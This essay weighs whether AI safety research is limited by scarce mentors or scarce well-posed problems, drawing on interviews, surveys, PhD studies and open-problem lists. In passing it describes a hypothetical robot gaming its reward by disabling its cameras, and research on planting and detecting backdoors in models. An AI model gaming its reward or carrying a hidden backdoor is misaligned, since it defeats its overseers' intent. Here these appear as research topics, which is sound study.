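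The Transmitter's *How to build a better scientist* cites a review which found that young scientists need at least 18 months before they move on to analysing data, interpreting findings and devising research questions. That figure doesn't hold everywhere, since Qi and Zhong analysed data within four days, but they didn't have to devise the question. A training programme that lasts a few months can give newcomers a problem much sooner than it can teach them to find one.

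Even people who have a good problem may want a mentor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online tracker for Nanda's list, has a column where people already working on a problem can ask for collaborators or mentors.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the two shortages interact. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Assume that the number of newcomers a field can absorb is the smallest of three quantities: the number of applicants, the number of juniors whom mentors have time to supervise, and the number of available problems. In symbols:

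absorbed = min(A, M × H / h, P)

Here A is the number of applicants, M the number of mentors, H the weekly hours each mentor gives, h the weekly hours each junior needs, and P the number of problems. H is 6 and A is 500, so the field never runs out of applicants.

| Mentors | Hours each junior needs | Problems | Juniors the mentors can supervise | Juniors absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
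| 75 | 3 | 80 | 150 | 80 |
| 50 | 3 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 3 | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 | 1 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

If 50 mentors give a total of 300 hours a week and each junior needs three of those hours because the problems are vague, the mentors can supervise 100 juniors. With only 80 problems, and one junior on each, the field has room for 80 juniors, and adding 25 mentors wouldn't change that. With 400 problems, the number of mentors limits the field to 100 juniors, and adding 25 mentors would raise that to 150.

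If specifying problems better cuts the help each junior needs to one hour, the original 50 mentors can supervise 300 juniors. The field then absorbs three times as many people without adding mentors or problems. Before the change, the mentors would have been right to say that their time was scarce, even though the remedy was to write better problem statements.

In the model, any mentor can supervise any junior on any problem, but a specialist in interpretability may be unable to supervise work on agent foundations. The model also leaves out the new problems that juniors need when they finish their first. If each problem takes twelve weeks, 80 juniors will get through almost 350 in a year. A field needs a steady supply of new problems, because even a long list may last only a few months. Some solved problems add to the supply by suggesting new ones.

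### Is a shortage of problems really a shortage of mentors' time?

Mentors write most of the problems, which leaves them less time for supervision. In the invented example, supervising one junior for twelve weeks takes 36 hours if the problem is vague and 12 hours if it is well specified, so a better problem statement saves 24 hours. If the statement takes eight hours to write, the mentor saves time overall as long as juniors take up more than one in three of these problems.

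The effort of writing an open problem usually can't benefit hundreds of readers, as the effort of writing a textbook can, because a second solution is worth much less than the first. The writer also has to judge whether a newcomer could finish the problem, and the only sure way to find out is to solve it first.

The people who do this work are often the ones newcomers want as mentors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had 29 authors, including Nanda.

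The missing-problems explanation is weaker if problems take little time to write. In the model, 50 mentors with 80 vague problems have 720 spare hours between them over twelve weeks. If each new problem took eight hours to write, they could add 16, for a total of 96, and supervise the juniors who took them. That would use nearly all their spare time, and the remaining shortage would be of mentors. But if each new problem took 100 hours of hard thinking, they could add only five.

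A lasting shortage of problems therefore needs another cause. Good problems may take a lot of work to write, or few people may be able to write them, as Flynn believed about disentanglement. Researchers may also neglect the task because they get more credit for solving problems than for stating them. Funders could deal with neglect by paying people to write problem statements, but that wouldn't help much if few people can do it well.

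### What do studies of doctoral students show?

Studies of PhD students give some idea of how much supervision matters in established fields. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) linked about 8,000 graduates in economics and related subjects from eight elite American universities to their advisors and later publications. If advisors' time were the limit, students in larger cohorts should publish less on average. *Dissertation Paths* found no sign of this. Each additional student added 1.4 to 1.6 papers in well-cited journals in the six years after graduation, which is close to the average for all students.

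Students of well-published advisors tended to publish more, but successful advisors may attract promising students. To separate the advisor's effect from this selection, Angrist and Diederichs compared whole cohorts at the same university as its advisors changed, for example when a prolific one moved elsewhere. Most of the apparent benefits became small or uncertain. An advisor's research output still seemed to help, but the number of students they had supervised made no clear difference.

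They also found that graduates whose theses cited an advisor's work published about 15 per cent more papers than otherwise similar graduates. The advisors may have passed on good questions, or students with good questions may have chosen advisors in the same area. The comparison of whole cohorts was too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

These results count against the idea that supervision always limits how many researchers a field can train, but they are weaker evidence about AI safety. Economics students take similar courses and learn methods that the field accepts, so each probably needs less individual help than someone working on a vague alignment problem. The universities were also very selective. MIT's economics department, for example, admitted 27 of 895 applicants in 2024.

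Losing supervisors can also do more harm than gaining them does good. Angrist and Diederichs cite Waldinger's 2010 study, which found that PhD students did worse after Nazi Germany expelled mathematics professors from their departments. The expulsions removed both supervision and a source of research questions, so the study doesn't show which loss hurt the students.

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) gives more support to the importance of mentoring. Students of early-career advisors published more and received more citations than students of older ones, and differences in the advisors' visible research records did not fully explain this. The paper suggests that possible reasons are the effort advisors put into mentoring or their example as role models. Students of late-career advisors did more "disruptive" work, roughly meaning work that later researchers cite instead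 of earlier work. The advisors who help students publish most may therefore not be the ones who help them open up new problems, though different kinds of students may also choose different advisors.

### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

In the model, the resource that isn't scarce goes partly unused. If problems are scarce, some mentors have time for juniors but no suitable problems to give them. If mentors are scarce, nobody works on some good problems while people who could solve them wait for supervision. Counting idle mentors and neglected problems would test this directly, but it would be difficult, since mentors fill spare hours with their own research and people may ignore a problem because it is too hard or not worth solving.

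Another test would be to add mentors without adding problems. More newcomers should then go on to do useful research if mentors are the limit, but few should if problems are. MIRI's disappointing workshops are only weak evidence of a shortage of problems, because they were too brief to be a fair test.

*The Apprentice Experiment* describes a longer trial, in which an alignment researcher took on just one apprentice. He was to spend a few months on projects, mostly outside alignment, that build skill with poorly understood problems. The mentor chose him mainly because he had publicly asked for an apprenticeship, and thought such initiative might be hard to find in others. Even if he succeeded, the result would be weak evidence about the typical applicant.

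More often, a new mentor also brings problems to work on. Kidd observed that MIRI had a long hiring freeze but hired five people immediately after one researcher joined. He took this as a sign that the field lacked "research leads", people with their own account of how AI could go wrong and what research would help. A research lead can both supervise people and tell them what to work on, so the hires could reflect a shortage of mentors or of problems.

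The reverse test would be to publish problems without adding mentors. If a shortage of problems is holding the field back, strangers should solve some of them and other researchers should use the results. Qi and Zhong are one example of strangers making progress. The number of people who finish matters much more than the number who sign up. If most of those who sign up stall and ask for supervision, the field probably lacks mentors too.

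Researchers could also compare subfields that differ in how many well-posed problems they have, such as mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations. They would need to count how many newcomers each subfield absorbs per experienced researcher, since larger subfields have more mentors. Other differences would still confuse the comparison. Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Good teaching material could bring in newcomers even if the supply of problems made no difference. Agent foundations also offers few jobs to people who fail at it, as Leong complained, so some may never try it.

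Another approach is to follow juniors after their supervision ends. If the field mainly lacked mentors, well-supervised juniors would probably continue with little help, and some would start supervising others. If it mainly lacked problems, many would probably stop after finishing the problems their mentor gave them, or move to a subfield with more to do. Salaries often end when supervision does, so a fair study would compare people with similar funding.

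Publications during training are a poor substitute for this follow-up. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) compares researchers by how independent they were of their advisors. The most and least independent groups published at similar rates during their PhDs, but differed considerably after graduation. The least independent students also had more successful advisors, with h-indexes (a measure of how often their papers are cited) 9 to 10 per cent higher on average. A junior researcher's early papers may therefore reflect a strong mentor, and can't show whether the junior will find the next problem alone.

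## What do employers, mentors and newcomers say is scarce?

Employers in AI safety mostly report a shortage of senior people who can supervise. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most on the technical side of the field. They told him that many talented juniors were arriving but organisations lacked the capacity to train them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, and money to hire more juniors doesn't raise that number.

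Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set a research agenda and contribute immediately. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would do serious damage. Some found three-month fellowships too short to show whether a junior could work independently or only did well under close supervision. A few large organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them.

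Teichman called his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he didn't say how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as the main limit. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since it pairs newcomers with mentors and asked for donations at the end of the report. But the interviewees decided whom to hire, so they should know why they turned juniors away.

### What did MATS hear in 2024?

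MATS had done a similar exercise in the winter and spring of 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews, each half an hour to two hours long, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiment. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do it, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

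Most employers wanted iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers even more, because they had grown too large for their founders to manage alone. Few employers wanted connectors. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's ideas and needed other people to carry them out. When asked about hiring another person with big ideas, one interviewee said there were plenty of such people and many of their ideas weren't very good.

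These answers count against the missing-problems explanation, because an organisation that didn't know what to work on would presumably want people with ideas. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and needed people to run them. In the comments, a member of the MATS team recalled interviewees asking for about 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The same person thought each research agenda could probably take on more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money.

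The interviews began as a check on a common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leadership, which turned out to be partly true. The claim fitted mid-sized organisations best, but even those often needed good managers more than original thinkers. Most small organisations already had plenty of ideas to work on.

The organisations MATS interviewed had already found something to work on. MATS couldn't have interviewed any that a shortage of problems had prevented from forming. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The interviews also concentrated on research into current AI technology and its likely successors, and the MATS team saw few openings for more theoretical work.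 The interviews therefore provide little evidence about agent foundations, the area where people had argued most strongly that problems were missing.

Funders of independent researchers were less tied to any one organisation's plans. They said they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see more proposals on a few promising directions than many speculative new agendas. Applicants could find some of these directions in published calls for proposals and in the agendas of MATS mentors. So by 2024 some funders were pointing newcomers to existing problems, though applicants still had to find a specific question within a research direction.

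### Did the field need mentors, projects or organisations?

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, then a researcher on the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, said the field was good at interesting young people in AI risk and fairly good at teaching them technical skills, but poor at getting them into full-time research jobs. He mainly blamed a lack of mentorship and of people to manage research. He added that "a lack of concrete projects for younger researchers to work on independently" made this worse.

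Chan gave no figures for his ranking. He had spent about eight hours on the post and warned that he was probably wrong about many of the facts. He also wasn't sure how serious the shortages were for employers, since the most capable and motivated young researchers might be doing fine. Almost everyone who had been in the field for more than a few years had entered without much help from the training programmes of 2023, so formal mentoring programmes were not essential for everyone, although some of them may have had informal mentors.

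Chan had seen concrete project ideas help interpretability grow, and he wanted people to write lists of them for other subfields. But he didn't want newcomers to write these lists, because many had already produced research agendas without knowing enough about the subject. He suggested that a writer should have completed an academic review of a related area and at least one project worthy of a conference paper. That is much less experience than most people need to lead a research team. If he was right, the field could find people to propose projects sooner than people to supervise them.

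Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that the field needed more organisations. Apollo Research, which he had recently started, had attracted more good applicants in its first hiring round than it could take. He thought these applicants could probably staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher included people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

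Hobbhahn said he had no solid method for this estimate and admitted that founding Apollo had biased him. If we take his figures literally, about nine in ten people in the wider group would have needed more than a month to become useful. His evidence therefore fits a shortage of mentors as well as a shortage of organisations. A founder can judge whether a rejected applicant looks capable, but not what they would have achieved in an organisation that doesn't exist.

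He also answered people who thought the field needed better agendas first. He accepted that more good agendas would lead to more organisations, but he didn't think a new group had to start with an agenda. Its members could spend a year repeating or extending other people's research, or ask established organisations for projects to take over, which he said they usually had. In time, the members would develop their own ideas.

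On this account, problems existed in 2023, but many were inside organisations, where strangers who didn't know whom to ask couldn't find them. Publishing a project also takes work, because a stranger needs the background and a reason to think the project is feasible, while colleagues can start from a short note and ask questions. Newcomers working alone could therefore have lacked problems even if every employer had more projects than staff.

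Hobbhahn made a similar argument about mentors. Many people who could mentor had well-paid jobs at large AI companies, with good colleagues and plenty of computing power, so they had little reason to spend time on newcomers. He thought some fairly junior people would already make good mentors, especially if they had managed people elsewhere, and that new organisations would let them practise. If he was right, employers were looking for more seniority than the work required. He didn't give examples of juniors who had succeeded as mentors.

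### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

In April 2026, the organisers of a new residency argued that the field's "binding constraint" had shifted from research to generalists, meaning people who can run programmes, manage staff, make grants or found organisations. They based this on two years of running training programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

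They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They expected about seven fellowships for other kinds of work to train around 300. They reported that a research vacancy typically drew dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for other kinds of work often drew hundreds of applicants, but no more than five met the main requirements, which included good knowledge of AI safety and strong commitment to its aims.

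The organisers wrote that the field lacked people rather than money or ideas. Their ideas were mostly for conferences, recruitment schemes, policy work and public communication, so this is little evidence of whether a junior researcher can find a good problem. A shortage of managers can also keep researchers out. In the discussion of the 2024 MATS report, a member of the MATS team estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. Ryan Kidd of MATS likewise told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers was the "low-hanging fruit" for people building the field.

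In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the most important role it was hiring for and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. This fits the explanation that newcomers lacked good problems, because interpretability had an unusually good supply of concrete projects, and we would expect supervision to become the next limit once problems are plentiful. However, the team wanted people to manage professional researchers and engineers, which is different from teaching beginners.

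The shortage of generalists looks less clear from the applicants' side. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders or recruiters already in it. The applicants had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one recruiter usually found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet some posts stayed open for months. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

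Employers had reasons to be cautious. At one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. But some delays came from employers who weren't sure what they wanted. A candidate with ten years in product management heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. Another candidate couldn't find an organisation that could say how it would use their skills. These employers had trouble turning a general need into a defined job. On the missing-problems explanation, researchers have similar trouble turning a general worry into a defined project.

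Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about hiring in AI safety, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. Similar complaints appear in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), where one commenter described how much persistence it took "simply to reach the starting line". The accounts show that people who seemed capable struggled to get in, but they don't show that employers were wrong to reject them.

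Many research fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, even though many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to an April 2026 review of the evidence on hiring that cites unpublished research. If mentors' time were the only limit, we would expect the programmes to fill every place. The organisers may think the remaining applicants aren't good enough, or "room" may refer to stipends and desks rather than mentors. Readers can't tell which without the unpublished figures.

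Each diagnosis matched what the people making it were offering. MATS provided mentors, Hobbhahn had started an organisation, and the residency would train generalists. The diagnoses may still be right, since people often start a programme because they have noticed something missing. But none of these people would have gained much from finding that the field lacked good problems, so their silence about it is only weak evidence that the field had enough.

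### What do newcomers say?

Newcomers often say they don't know what to work on, but it is hard to tell whether they need a problem or someone to help them choose one. A clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently entered the field, most of whom had become interested between six and 18 months earlier. Only two had a financially stable job in AI safety. Almost all found the field hard to navigate, with many topics and no obvious order to study them in.

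One of the 14 interviewees wanted to do interpretability research but didn't know how to make it useful, and thought that only people at a few organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were qualified to advise. The psychologist concluded that introductory courses suited absolute beginners and that people with more experience needed mentors. Most of the interviewees came from one online community and had answered a request to discuss their problems, so the group probably included few people who had found it easy to enter the field.

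Chris Leong had earlier spoken to a wider range of people for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, including established researchers, organisers and people who had given up. He warned that the sample wasn't random and that he had avoided contacting very senior people for fear of wasting their time. Logan, a researcher funded to study someone else's agenda, told him, "Lots of people want to do something, but have no idea what to do." Logan wanted established researchers to write research proposals for juniors, so that juniors wouldn't have to invent their own. But he also wanted individual calls in which mentors could pass on unwritten knowledge.

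The most useful evidence in Leong's interviews came from AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams of newcomers work on research projects. At first the teams thought up projects and asked researchers to mentor them. Remmelt, one of the organisers, said teams often chose poor projects and mentors often weren't interested in them, which made it hard to find mentors who would come back. For the next camp, the organisers asked mentors to propose the projects. Adam Shimi, who coordinated the mentors, expected them to join more camps if they found the projects interesting.

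A shortage of mentors doesn't fully explain this, since the camp was short of mentors partly because the newcomers had brought them bad problems. Leong's interviews took place before the camp had tried the new arrangement, so they don't show whether it worked. The new arrangement also still relied on experienced researchers, who now had to supply the problems as well as supervise the teams.

Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, told Leong that he mentored 14 newcomers for half an hour a week each, then kept half of them and gave each an hour a week. Both arrangements took seven hours a week for conversations alone, even though another organisation handled the interviews and logistics. He thought newcomers needed a detailed picture of AI and its risks. Reading wasn't enough, in his view, because they had to be able to question that picture, so a better problem statement wouldn't have replaced the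 conversations.

One of Leong's anonymous interviewees said that senior researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field might have no more insight than anyone else. A commenter argued that newcomers who do whatever a senior researcher suggests may never find the new approach the field needs, while those told to think for themselves will probably do so in ways they already know, since most people's ideas are less original than they expect.

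In 2022, complaints about vague problems and about supervision also appeared together in a list that grew out of a project by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Apart had hoped to hold at least 40 interviews and collect 100 survey responses about what frustrated people in the field. The list included a lack of supervision and too little feedback from top researchers, along with disagreement about which solutions were promising, unclear definitions, a shortage of benchmarks and too few good ways of breaking large problems into smaller ones.

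One entry was nearly the opposite complaint, that AI safety already had many fairly clear problems but gave people little encouragement or reward for solving them. The list doesn't show how many people made each complaint, so we can't tell from it which was most common. The respondents also weren't all newcomers. According to a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, several leading researchers took the survey in person.

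A survey in Australia and New Zealand was designed to rank the barriers. Its organiser held 35 interviews of about an hour each, used them to list 15 barriers, and asked 37 people to rate how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Just over half of the 37 hoped to work in AI safety, and the rest already did. The table gives average ratings for some of the barriers.

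| Barrier | Technical work (21 people) | Governance and policy (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Lack of local, well-paid jobs | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Uncertainty about where to apply their skills | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 | 1.69 |

People in technical work rated a lack of mentorship as their worst barrier. The list of 15 barriers did not include a lack of good problems. The organiser drew the list from long interviews, so it seems few interviewees had named this as a major difficulty, though some may have described it as uncertainty about where to apply their skills. The sample was small, and a shortage of mentors in Australia or New Zealand may be partly due to distance from the field's main centres.

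People who had already chosen a research topic also wanted more guidance. An independent researcher in London, who had come close to getting jobs at two AI organisations, found it hard to know whether to continue with an idea or try another. Progress was slow, and nobody experienced was nearby to give feedback. Another independent researcher wanted a group to share routine programming with and a reviewer to point out mistakes, but neither researcher complained of having nothing to work on.

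Newcomers can also misjudge what is holding them back. Someone who isn't suited to research may find it easier to blame a lack of mentors or jobs. After months on a badly chosen problem, a newcomer may think a mentor would have saved the project, when a better problem would have needed less help. Employers could correct some of these mistakes by explaining rejections, but many give applicants little or no feedback.

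### Is a demand for people who set agendas a demand for mentors?

Employers who want senior researchers to "set research agendas" could lack either mentors or problems, as in Kidd's example of the research lead at MIRI. Teichman's interviewees mentioned agenda-setting together with the ability to work without supervision, so his report doesn't show which shortage mattered more.

For small organisations in 2024, a shortage of supervision is the better explanation. Their founders already had agendas and showed little interest in hiring another connector. In a reply to a reader of the later report, Teichman said that AI companies still wanted iterators but had begun to prefer those with "extreme research taste" or some of a connector's abilities, partly because they expected AI to take over routine experiments. He hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

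At the AI companies, the two shortages are harder to tell apart. Their safety teams had a backlog of experiments, but they also had questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and they wanted experienced iterators who could do this. Suppose a team wants to know whether training a chatbot to be more polite makes it less honest. Before a junior can begin, someone has to choose the chatbot, decide what counts as a dishonest answer and find a fair comparison. If a senior researcher does this in weekly meetings with the junior, the team will call it supervision, though much of it is turning the question into a well-posed problem.

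Interviewers could distinguish a shortage of well-posed problems from a shortage of mentors by asking supervisors how they spend their time with juniors. Time spent deciding what the junior should do would suggest that problems are scarce, while time spent finding errors or teaching methods would suggest that mentors are. The MATS reports don't include this breakdown. Teichman describes research taste as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. An employer who insists on it is asking new staff to provide part of what a good problem statement would supply.

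Teaching more people this ability also takes mentors' time. According to yams and colleagues, an iterator needs technical ability, a problem and a supportive community, and can become useful fairly quickly. A connector needs to talk with experts over a long period, and those experts have little time to spare. A field whose mentors spend all their time on current projects may therefore train few people who can produce the next projects.

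## What were lists of open problems meant to do, and did newcomers use them?

Between 2014 and 2022, experienced researchers wrote several long lists of open problems in AI safety, partly to give other people something to work on. Most lists were for readers who already did research, but Neel Nanda wrote his list of problems in mechanistic interpretability for beginners. According to public records that volunteers kept of who was working on which problem, people mostly took up the easiest and most clearly specified ones. Nanda stopped recommending the list after 19 months, although nobody had yet taken up most of the problems.

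### Lists for people who already did research

MIRI published one of the earliest lists in December 2014, hoping that the open problems would guide researchers who were eager to start work on alignment. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divided MIRI's research into topics such as decision theory, the specification of human values, and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved). Six supporting papers, listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), went into more detail, and there was also an annotated bibliography.

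Another topic in MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* was how an AI system should represent the world: "How should a general reasoner mathematically model states of the physical world?" A newcomer could hardly start on this alone, because it isn't clear what kind of mathematics would count as an answer or how to tell a good answer from a bad one. MIRI's researchers treated stating the problem precisely as research in itself, as in the supporting paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. A trained mathematician might have been able to continue from that paper. The Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the agenda, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda link*, described it as mainly for a technical audience, including AI scientists.

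MIRI's *New paper* (2016) reported substantial progress on the agenda, including a breakthrough in logical uncertainty. But MIRI's own research team did this work, so it doesn't show that newcomers could use the problems without help.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for machine learning researchers in general. They thought that discussions of extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal, could become speculative and imprecise, so they looked for problems that people could study by experiment straight away. They illustrated all five of their problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

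- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own cameras.
- Scalable oversight: people can check the robot's work only occasionally, but it still has to learn what they want.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
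- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office and now has to work safely in a factory.

Side effects are hard to define in general. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues first considered a penalty of d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its original state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would resist every change to the room, including changes other people wanted to make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as staying the same.

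A newcomer could start without solving all of this. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a researcher could "make a toy environment with some simple goal (like moving a block)" and fill it with vases. The researcher would rearrange the vases for each attempt and test whether the program learned to avoid them without being explicitly told to. A junior researcher who knew reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, could start on this alone and measure success by counting broken vases.

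Their suggestion for scalable oversight was just as clear. A program would learn to play Atari video games while receiving its true score only a few times, and would otherwise rely on the score displayed on the screen. The researcher could compare it with a program that ignored all the unscored attempts, and try to make it learn almost as fast as one that received every score. For reward hacking, part of the task was still to design experiments in which the problem would appear. Amodei and colleagues called their ideas on reward hacking and side effects preliminary.

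Other researchers took up the problem of side effects. DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments. In one of them, a program has to reach a location without changing its surroundings irreversibly, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites several more papers on the subject. The citations show that researchers found the problem useful, but not how many of them were newcomers or would otherwise have had nothing to work on.

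Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that researchers recognised the importance of safety, but that it was often unclear which problems to prioritise or how to make progress. This is close to the view that the field lacked good problems for newcomers. They divided the subject into making systems robust, monitoring them, aligning them, and reducing wider dangers such as cyberattacks, and suggested research directions for each. They expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers.

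One problem Hendrycks and colleagues listed was detecting backdoors, which are hidden flaws planted in a system to make it misbehave in particular circumstances. For example, a facial recognition system might let anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery into a building. A junior with some training in machine learning could start on this alone by planting a backdoor in a small model and testing whether existing methods find it. The result is easy to check because the junior knows where the backdoor is. The researchers also proposed a contest between people who plant backdoors and people who look for them.

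They were much less specific about value clarification, which meant building AI systems that could help people find mistakes in their own values. They suggested that researchers start by trying to "build a system to score highly in the philosophy olympiad". The score would be a clear test, but a beginner in 2021 would have had no obvious way to raise it, and a high score wouldn't show that the system could correct anyone's values.

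Hendrycks later co-wrote a companion post for readers worried about human extinction, because he expected many academics to be unreceptive to that subject. The post gives each problem up to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. All four of its alignment problems get three dots for both importance and neglectedness. Honesty, moral decision-making and "power-averseness", which means training AI systems not to gain more power than they need, get two for tractability, and value clarification gets one. A newcomer using the ratings would therefore have had a reason to avoid value clarification, but no reason to prefer any one of the other three.

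The post left specific project ideas to the 2021 paper. A newcomer who wanted to study power-averseness would learn from the post that only a handful of people were working on it and that plenty of easy technical work remained, but would then have to look for a direction in the paper and design an experiment. The post also acknowledged that many other alignment problems still had no concrete form.

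### A list for beginners

Nanda published his list in December 2022 as a series of posts, one for each category of problem. He thought mechanistic interpretability had many easy questions that nobody had studied, and he wanted to show this with examples. He wrote mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start, so he chose the problems he thought would be easiest to make progress on and left out many important but less concrete ones.

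Volunteers later put the problems into searchable tables. Jay Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and Kunvar made another online tracker, which lists 339 problems. Nanda graded the problems from A to D and warned that the grades were rough, subjective guesses.

| Grade | Nanda's description | Number in Kunvar's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners, and should take a few days to two weeks | 64 |
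| B | Possible for beginners, but should take at least several weeks | 169 |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps an internship of two or three months | 91 |
| D | An ambitious but rough idea that needs a lot of planning | 15 |

If the grades are about right, beginners could attempt more than two thirds of the problems. One grade A problem is to repeat a published study on a different language model. The study examined how a model identifies who receives something in a sentence such as "John gave a bottle of milk to Mary", and the beginner could copy almost all of the original code.

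Nanda also supplied much of what a beginner would need. For each category he explained why the problems mattered, warned about common mistakes and linked to further reading. He had written a guide to the basic skills and an explanation of the jargon. His software library, TransformerLens, lets researchers look inside language models and included 12 small models to practise on. His website Neuroscope shows which passages of text most strongly activate each neuron in several models.

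The first problem on the list is a good test of how much this helped. In Bailey's spreadsheet it reads, "How far can you get deeply reverse engineering a neuron in a 1L model?" "1L" means the model has one layer, which makes the work easier because each neuron directly raises or lowers the model's scores for possible next words. Nanda graded the problem between B and C.

He advised readers to start by copying an existing code notebook, then to find a text in which the model reliably predicts one correct word and a nearly identical text with a different correct word. For example, they could ask a model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, then ask the same about the Colosseum. Measuring how much more strongly the model predicts "Paris" than "Rome" lets them ignore its general tendency to name a European capital. They can then copy parts of the network's activity from one case to the other and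 see which parts change the answer.

One reader who had loaded a one-layer model still felt lost. In an earlier tutorial, Nanda had given a specific task and a way to measure success, but here the reader didn't know what the model could do or what to measure. Nanda told the reader to browse Neuroscope for an interesting neuron, find a predictable task that the model performs, and follow the tutorial. In effect, he replaced the problem with a more specific one. This is part of a mentor's job, though he did it in a public comment that anyone with the same difficulty could read. Qi and Zhong hadn't needed this help with the sorting problem, because the problem statement gave them the task and the correct answers.

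### How many of the problems did people take up?

Bailey's spreadsheet has one column for finished work and another for people who have started on a problem or would like to. He wanted to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Readers propose entries in comments, and he approves them.

Of the first 98 problems, 28 have an entry in at least one of these columns. These 98 cover the first three of the list's nine categories (small language models, larger language models and simple algorithmic tasks) and the first few problems of the fourth.

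| Grade | Problems | Problems with an entry | Entries that link to some work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| Between B and C | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| D or another mixed grade | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 28 | 20 |

Newcomers seem to have used the list much as Nanda intended. People had taken up nearly all the grade A problems, about a quarter of those at grade B and only two of the 18 at grade C. Some entries clearly come from students: one links to a final project for a university course, another is from someone planning a bachelor's thesis, and a third is from someone doing a project for an introductory AI safety course.

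Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Five of the 11 grade B problems on algorithmic tasks have an entry, but none of the 16 on small language models does, although Nanda thought the two sets were about equally hard. The algorithmic problems give the reader a task with a right answer, such as adding two five-digit numbers. Many of the problems on small language models are more like the one that confused Nanda's reader. One is to find out how a two-layer model differs from a one-layer model. People also took up five grade B problems on larger language models, and each was about a specific behaviour, such as closing brackets or choosing the right pronoun.

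This comparison supports the explanation that newcomers lacked good problems. Those who wanted to work on small language models had free software, ready-made models and written advice, but they rarely signed up for problems without a clear task. Nobody signed up for the four problems where Nanda invited readers to "choose your own adventure" by finding their own behaviour to study. But the numbers are small, and a few of the neglected problems on small language models were also quite specific. Some newcomers may also have preferred algorithmic tasks because they could imitate Nanda's well-known study of modular addition.

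The spreadsheet leaves out people who never told Bailey about their work. It doesn't include Qi and Zhong's study, and its entry for sorting fixed-length lists links to code under another name. Kunvar's tracker lists someone working on a problem that has no entry in the spreadsheet. People with a supervisor and colleagues would have had less reason to register, so the spreadsheet may omit many of the more successful projects.

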